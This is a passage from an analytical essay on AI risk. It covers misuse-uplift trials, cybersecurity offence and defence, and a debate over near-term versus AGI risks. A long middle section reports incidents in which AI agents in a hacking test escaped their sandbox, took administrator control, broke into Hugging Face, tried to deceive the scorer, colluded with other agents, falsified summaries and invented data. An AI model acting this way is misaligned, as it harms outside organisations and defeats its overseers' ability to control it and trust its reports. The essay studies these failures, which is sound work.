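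Trials of only written or computer-based work have sometimes found much larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of them, including one by the research organisation RAND and the one in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

| Trial | Kind of work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Attack plans by 15 small teams | No significant difference |
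| Anthropic, 2024 | Weapons-related tasks for 30 participants, with Claude 3 | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Written plans | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Computer-based biology tasks for novices | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work by 153 novices | No significant difference |

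The tasks and participants differ too much for the ratios to form a trend. But the last two rows are useful to compare, since both studies used models from about the same period. They show that a person can get much better at answering biology questions without getting much better at laboratory work.

Developers have not waited for better trials before adding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic went further in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". However, it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

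This judgement is compatible with Hong's result because it concerns a newer model and people with more resources. A trained team can spot a wrong sequence and already has the manual skills that novices lack. But the judgement comes from the developer, and outsiders cannot check it as they can a published trial. Anthropic said in September, as WDBO reported, that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. The same caution applies to that statement, and blocking a request does not show how far the person would have got.

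### Persuasion in a trial and in a campaign

Some attackers need only to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with five groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The people being persuaded rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

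AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. It beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After a coaching programme in which they practised against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were poor at recognising them. A propagandist who does not care about accuracy would therefore lose little persuasiveness by making things up.

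In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking with AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is a good test of uplift because it compares AI with professionals, but the bonus was small and the researchers had given it to the participants.

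Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

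A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot. The political conversations in the trial lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Suppose a campaign contacts a million voters and 1% of them hold such a conversation. If the trial's averages applied, those 10,000 people would move by 12.9 points at first, but the average shift across all million would be only 0.13 points. Several months later, that overall average would be about 0.02 points. These points measure agreement and do not translate directly into votes.

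AI would still save the campaign labor. Ten thousand conversations of 14 minutes would take one person more than 2,300 hours, whereas a computer can hold many at once. Repeated conversations might also make the effect last longer, but the researchers have not tested this. The trial is strong evidence that AI persuades better than people in text, but much weaker evidence that it can change the result of an election.

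### Fraud losses

A fraudster's persuasion only has to last until the money has gone, and it does not have to be better than a skilled human's. In a 2024 study, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test e-mails to 101 people. Personalised messages written entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click a link, as did messages by human experts, while generic messages got 12%. AI therefore greatly helps a novice who would otherwise have sent generic messages, but mainly saves time for an expert.

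The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of about $893 million. That was about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses from all reported internet crime.

This share could be far too low, because many victims do not report a fraud or cannot tell that a message or voice was generated by AI. But the $893 million could be too high as a measure of what AI added to fraud losses. If the same fraudsters would have taken three-quarters of that money without AI, the technology added about $220 million. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it cannot be worked out from complaint forms. Researchers would need to compare similar frauds with and without AI, as Heiding's group did with harmless e-mails.

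### Do defenders gain as much?

AI's help to attackers might matter little if it helps defenders at least as much. This is a serious objection in cybersecurity, because a software company can inspect its own code before release. Anthropic used this argument to explain why it continues to release models that attackers can misuse, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the GTG-1002 data.

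In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Later evidence shows large gains in finding software flaws. In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws the AI model Mythos Preview had helped find. Mozilla had early access to the model, a team of engineers, and a browser that can update itself on users' computers.

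Repairs elsewhere have been slower. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, also in April, it said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. This was partly because the discoveries were recent. But someone also has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else, and many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

Customers then have to install the repair. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the known flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, such as those for remote access, and that the median time to do so was 32 days. Attackers can also use a published repair to learn where the flaw was. If an attacker needs ten days to turn that information into a working exploit, an organisation that takes 32 days to install the repair is exposed for 22 days.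 If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure rises to 31 days unless the organisation also becomes faster.

The balance therefore depends heavily on who is defending. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* describes an open letter from August 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations warned that there might be only months to strengthen defences. They were particularly concerned about hospitals and public institutions with outdated software. Some signatories sell AI and security products, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. Still, the repair times support their point about slow organisations, and the Russian group's self-rebuilding malware shows that attackers can also respond faster to new defences.

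Outside cybersecurity, defenders often have no equivalent of a software patch. A bank can use AI to detect suspicious payments, but it cannot stop its customers from tending to trust a familiar voice. In biology, a person who misuses a model may need to succeed only once, while a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and distribute even if AI helps to design it. Controls on materials and on access to models matter more in biology because they act before the harm occurs.

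## Harmful acts by AI agents that nobody ordered

In the espionage campaign of 2025, a person chose each target and Claude did most of the work that followed. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without any person telling them to. A human hacker who did the same could face prosecution. The break-in was an accident under the rule that separates accidents from misuse, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it. Unlike in most accidents, though, the agents took private data, tried to falsify their own records and divided the work among hundreds of participants.

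### A test with unsolvable tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Developers run such tests to learn what a model can do before they decide how to restrict it, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

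Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The test's makers did not plan to include unsolvable tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. They estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for the research group METR, and Greenblatt works for another, Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

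Agents had already caused trouble in training when they met similar obstacles. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it kept trying to reach them. Four days later, another agent lacked a file and left a note asking for it in a software store that many agents shared. Others found such notes, and the store became a message board. By late May, agents were using it to help each other reach the internet, and by the end of June they had administrator control of the store. On 4 July, their traffic disabled it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which incidentally erased the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

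### Five days in July

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and submitting those flags would have earned full marks. However, some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent most of the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

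This search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs, and on 11 July they got into its internal systems. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Once the attack gathered pace, over 90% of the agents then active on the board joined it. The attackers were still a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Even if there were only 20,000, no more than 3.5% took part.

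About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI found that agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later acknowledged limited use of four accounts on other services.

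Activity dropped on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible, although its staff had seen several signs of trouble:

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
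| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the software store | They rebuilt it, and testing resumed two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
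| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's network | OpenAI began stopping the tests, linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July |

By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, locked away the research model, and later paused some training of new models.

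### Accounts of the agents' motive

The first reports likened the models to students stealing an answer key. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In August, OpenAI still called the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

Wijk and colleagues disagree about the emphasis. They argue that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because by the time of the attack they could already produce any flag and had little need of an answer key. The investigators had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions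 or records as the main motive for about 30.

These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the classifying, and the investigators had no time to check its labels in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives its behaviour. OpenAI's report also describes the worry about the scorer, so the two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest.

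If the agents had attacked only to get the answers, developers could prevent such attacks by keeping the answers out of reach. But agents that try to deceive a scorer may attack whatever they expect to judge their work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called the attack an "elaborate cover up", but nearly all the deception Wijk's group found targeted automated checks. Reasoning about how to hide from people was rare and weak.

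Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One decided against running unauthorised code there, then ran it when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to e-mail a dataset's owner because it would be manipulative. No agent alerted a person. Between three and six considered reporting what they had seen but did not, for reasons such as that it was not their job or that they had nobody to tell.

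### Three other organisations and six more disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, the first in April. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected, or about one in 23,500.

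The cause at Anthropic was simpler than at OpenAI. A "configuration error" had left an outside partner's test environment open to the internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The models were playing a hacking game and mistook the real systems for part of it, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic told them on 27 July.

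In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases, which ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes:

- An unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its own work, so as to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries to cover up mistakes or misbehaviour.
- A model asked for a company's earnings figures searched for other people's exposed access keys and used them without permission. When this failed, it invented the figures.
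- A model that had worked out an answer about lake sizes needed a source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and did not tell the user.
- In the last two cases, agents shared information through a software repository and a public file-hosting site, although the second task allowed only local files.

The cases of the lake and the earnings figures show that a model can overstep its permissions even outside a hacking exercise. They do not show how often this happens, and OpenAI warned against using them to judge that. Lowenstein Sandler wrote after the July announcements that two disclosures did not establish a pattern across the industry. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had, by then or soon afterwards, documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions,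 escaped from tests or faked results. Isolated errors therefore do not explain these incidents well, though nobody knows how often they occur.

### Negligence in testing

Much of this looks like ordinary carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI already had a program that reads agents' reasoning and reports dangerous behaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the program's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

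OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly about blame. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while the shorter summary says they "should have". The stronger wording fits the evidence better, because on 27 June the responders knew that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and using the shared store to reach the network, and the run continued.

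The original escape is harder to blame on anyone, because OpenAI had tested the barriers and the agents got past them through previously unknown flaws. Carelessness also explains only why nobody stopped the agents. A better-run test would have contained them, but they would probably still have tried to escape.

### Rewards for success

OpenAI's review of training helps explain why they tried. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This is reward hacking, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect of it, because the reward did not account for harm to outsiders.

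The unsolved tasks also fit this explanation. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. If an agent has learned to persist and has earned nothing for reporting that a task is broken, it has little left to try except methods its developers did not want. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely or asking for clarification.

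But trying to pass the test does not explain everything the agents did. Some agents gathered information for the others by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. One ended its run early, with a large budget left, after others urged it to make the sacrifice. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from training in which agents had worked in teams. That would resemble the fine-tuning experiments, where a habit learned in one setting appeared in another. Wijk and colleagues did not test this idea because the agreed scope of their inquiry excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

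### An early loss of control

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body that Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, presented a report on AI agents to the General Assembly. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio on three conditions that could lead to loss of control, "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it ...". He said that all three had come together that summer.

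At OpenAI, the agents' goal was to deceive the scorer at other people's expense. They could find unknown flaws and combine them. In their environment, they had a shared store and days to run, and no monitor read their reasoning. If harm requires all three conditions (the goal, the capability and the environment), removing any one should prevent it, and developers can change the environment fastest. The panel doubts that changing the environment will keep working. It warned that current training can produce agents that knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do, and that today's safeguards may fail against agents able to plan around them.

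By the panel's definition, people lost control for a time. Nobody directed the agents to Hugging Face, and the barriers did not constrain them. After the July repairs, the agents regained a message board and internet access in about a day. People did stop the agents, but OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible.

There is little evidence of anything worse. OpenAI shut the models down once it acted, and the investigators found no sign that the models had any aim beyond the test and helping other agents. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The panel's definition covers both a two-week failure and a permanent one, so meeting it does not make a permanent failure likely. In February, Bengio's earlier report had concluded that systems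 at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The July events show that systems could at least escape control briefly when nobody was watching closely.

### Do tests without safeguards count?

A developer can reply that all this happened under conditions that customers never encounter. OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very long runs and messages between agents. The tests also lacked the instructions, filters and automatic review used in its public products. When the company repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

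This is good evidence that safeguards work, though it comes from the developer and doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. Suppose safeguards cut the rate of attempted break-ins from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000. A company that runs ten million tasks a day would still see 100 attempts daily. Ordinary tasks are seldom impossible hacking problems, so the real number should be far lower, but nobody has published it. Averages also mislead when agents can communicate. At Hugging Face, a single agent found the first way in, and hundreds followed within hours.

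OpenAI had removed protections around the models, but it had not trained either model to ignore the rules. According to Wijk and colleagues, the research model was not a special version built to comply with every request or to display dangerous behaviour. The test itself caused the harm. Developers have to switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so tests are among the settings where the most capable models run with the least protection. The reply is a good reason not to predict ChatGPT's behaviour from these events, but it does not reassure organisations that a test might affect.

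### What intent can still sort

Intent is a poor way to sort risks. In these cases, all the victims had an intruder in their systems, but the intrusions could be classified by intent in several ways or not at all. OpenAI's staff did not intend the attack, but some agents wrote that it was outside their task and joined anyway, which would be strong evidence of intent in a person. Anthropic's models took their targets for part of a game, and a person who made that mistake might be excused. Intent still matters when courts decide whom to punish, and it can help investigators predict what a human attacker will do next.

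Calling everything an accident does not help much either. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes Anthropic's case to a malfunction of the models due to misconfigured test environments. But the exercise had asked the models to hack, and they did. The network failed to contain them, so it needed the most urgent repair.

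The agents at OpenAI looked for a way round each obstacle, though no person was directing them. People often expect this only from a malicious person, and assume an accident simply happens again or does not. Because such agents look for ways round a defence, a barrier around them needs to be as strong as one against criminals.

It is more useful to ask what caused the behaviour, who could have prevented or stopped it, and whether anyone could have foreseen it in enough detail to take a precaution:

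| Case | Cause | Who had control | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | A person's instructions | The operators; Anthropic, which could close their accounts | Yes, in kind |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Rewarded cheating, impossible tasks, messages from other agents | OpenAI | Cheating yes; an escape of this kind from late May at the latest |
| Anthropic's three incidents | A hacking exercise with an open connection | Anthropic and its testing partner | Yes, by checking the connection |
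| Health program that predicted costs | A poor proxy for illness | The manufacturer and the hospitals | Yes, by comparing patients' health |

The cause column shows what to repair, such as a reward or a network setting. The control column shows who has to repair it, including when several organisations share the duty. The foreseeability column shows whether the harm was a surprise or followed a warning that people ignored, which can change within one incident, as it did at OpenAI between early May and late June. Foreseeability also matters for liability, which does not always require intent. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, complained in September that AI companies were asking for regulation to escape liability for their own products.

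A practical weakness of this classification is that the company under investigation usually holds the evidence for all three columns. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model themselves and could examine only the dates OpenAI chose. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgement calls. METR has since asked that outside experts be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse the models' training data. Without such access, outsiders can describe what the agents did at Hugging Face, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how training made the agents likely to do it.

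## Should near-term harms come first?

Even before the Hugging Face break-in, people disagreed about which AI dangers should get priority for money, researchers and legislators' time. Both sides can cite the break-in. Those who worry about AGI see agents that escaped their developer's control, while those who worry about present harms see a company that tested its software carelessly and let it break into someone else's servers.

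The case for putting the present first has three premises:

1. Near-term harms are real, while the risks of AGI are speculative.
2. Attention and money that go to AGI risk are lost to near-term harms.
3. Work on AGI risk does little to reduce near-term harms.

The argument's conclusion, that near-term harms should have priority, does not yet follow. A householder may sensibly buy fire insurance before repairing a dripping tap, although the drip is real and the fire may never happen. Anyone who makes the argument must also hold that speculative risks deserve little weight, even when the possible loss is enormous. The argument therefore depends heavily on what "speculative" means.

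### Who makes the argument

In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, said that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). He did not mind other people setting up committees on the subject, but he did not want to sit on one. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he explains that overpopulation might one day kill people on a colonised Mars and would then be urgent, but that nobody can work on it productively now. Ng did expect AI to take people's jobs, and according to Stanford's *Andrew Ng*, he thought that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash AI's real effects on society.

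Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models, made a more political version of the argument in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had just called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In a statement published by the research institute DAIR (2023), the group replied that such "hypothetical risks" distract from harms that companies are already causing, including the exploitation of workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Margaret Mitchell, one of the group, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of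 us don't have".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most detailed case for putting near-term harms first in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. On that assumption, they consider inequality, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the loss of social trust far more important than a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. They describe a future in which AI is much more advanced than it is today and people still control it.

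### How far off is AGI?

"Speculative" can mean far off. Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. Forecasts made in 2026 give much earlier dates, but they vary widely, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, listed a date in July 2026 for each of two long-running questions about general AI. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. The Decoder reported in May 2026 what Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects.

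| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a text-based Turing test, does well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, does well on expert exams and programming problems, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
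| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Jack Clark | An AI system that builds its successor without human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |

The institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Its experts gave that a median chance of 80%, so their answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

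Narayanan and Kapoor would discount the early dates. They point to another Metaculus question, on "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends only on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A system could pass such exams without being able to replace a professional. Clark also works for a company that sells AI. But the later dates may be too late, since the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. None of these forecasts supports a delay of centuries.

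Even if superhuman AI is far off, that does not settle whether near-term harms should come first, because the time to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes an exchange in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. He was disputing Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*, but that argument does not assume that such machines are near.

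Ng's better point was that nobody knew how to do anything useful, but this has become less true. Researchers can now study models that cheat on tests, hide their cheating or get around barriers, and they can measure whether a remedy works. They do not know whether it would also work on a much more capable system.

### Harm that nobody has observed

A risk may also be speculative because nobody has seen the harm happen. Nobody has seen harm from AGI, because AGI does not exist, and nobody could observe human extinction before it was too late to act.

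The agent incidents of 2026 provide limited evidence. They show that software can pursue an aim nobody gave it, but they do not show agents seeking power for its own sake. They include only some of the early steps in the permanent takeover that some people predict.

Several near-term risks also involve harms that have not yet been observed. Nobody has documented a novice making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, and there is no good evidence that AI has changed the outcome of an election. If unobserved harms deserved no attention, developers would have been wrong to add safeguards against biological weapons, which few people who want to put near-term harms first would accept.

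### Is there a mechanism?

Critics may instead mean that nobody has explained how the harm would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises the usual explanation, which rests on two of Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals. A superintelligent machine built to make paperclips might therefore stop people from turning it off and take resources they need to live, without any malice.

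Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give such a machine the opportunity. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to behave well in unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. They accept that a system might behave well only during testing, and that leading models already show some deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem and say better AI will also help to detect it.

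Events since then support them only in part. OpenAI restricted access to its research model after the break-in, but the model had done the damage during a test, before anyone had decided to trust it with real work. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, often cheated, so companies do not always wait for a model to behave well before releasing it.

The explanation is weaker where it moves from what a machine would try to do to what it could do. A machine may have reason to resist being switched off and still be unable to. Bostrom's two theses concern what an intelligent system would try to do, but a takeover also requires enough ability to defeat everyone who would try to stop it. Whether a machine could succeed depends on how capable AI becomes and how well people prepare, which nobody can work out from the theses.

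### Risks without a reliable probability

Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" more narrowly, for a risk that may turn out to be zero, where further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on decisions that people have yet to make. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid.

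They also doubt that anyone can give a useful probability for an AI catastrophe. Car insurers can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. For an AI catastrophe there are no similar past events and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It notes that forecasts of nuclear war are also personal judgements. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is harder to forecast, but considers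 this a difference of degree.

They add a comparison with early March 2020, when some commentators thought a pandemic was too uncertain to worry about. They think the mistake was to treat great uncertainty as proof of safety. They acknowledge that a critic could cite scares that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 10% is too weak a basis for an exact comparison of costs and benefits. But their asteroid example does not help anyone who wants to set speculative risks aside, because astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to fund research on AI's risks, monitor failures and prefer policies that would help no matter who turns out to be right. Their distinction therefore supports spending money on finding out more before imposing drastic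 restrictions. It also does not clearly favour the harms they rank first because, as the AI Futures researchers point out, nobody knows whether AI will strengthen or weaken social trust.

### Does concern about AGI crowd out other concerns?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about AI catastrophe make people less worried about present problems. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly in the United States but also in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about threats to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various dangers.

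The headlines had some effect, since they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
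| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large would their impact be? (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large would their impact be? (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P* value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, that many tests would produce three or four results below 0.05 by chance. Only perceived impact fell, and that fall narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study considered immediate harms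 more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that people who hear about one danger forget the other. However, participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the results are only weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a day on one bill has less time for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

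There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of catastrophe. But that attention might have grown more without the talk of catastrophe. Suppose a government raises its spending on present harms from £8 million to £9 million while its spending on AGI risk rises from £2 million to £6 million. Work on present harms has lost money only if it would otherwise have received more than £9 million, and nobody can observe that. Worry about AGI may also have attracted money that would never have gone to AI safety of any kind.

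The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its agenda in 2026 by dropping bias and privacy. But it still covered present-day fraud and cyberattacks, so concern about AGI did not simply displace attention to current harms.

A conflict between policies is harder to resolve than a shortage of money, because a larger budget does not remove the need to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting who can obtain powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power in a few companies. Publishing models for anyone to download would spread that power, but make a dangerous system harder to control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that limits on access would gain a few months at most, because downloadable models follow closely behind the leading ones. They would rather help hospitals, schools and power companies withstand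 attacks. The AI Futures researchers reply that they do not want to ban downloadable models while leaving the companies' own models alone.

### Remedies that serve both

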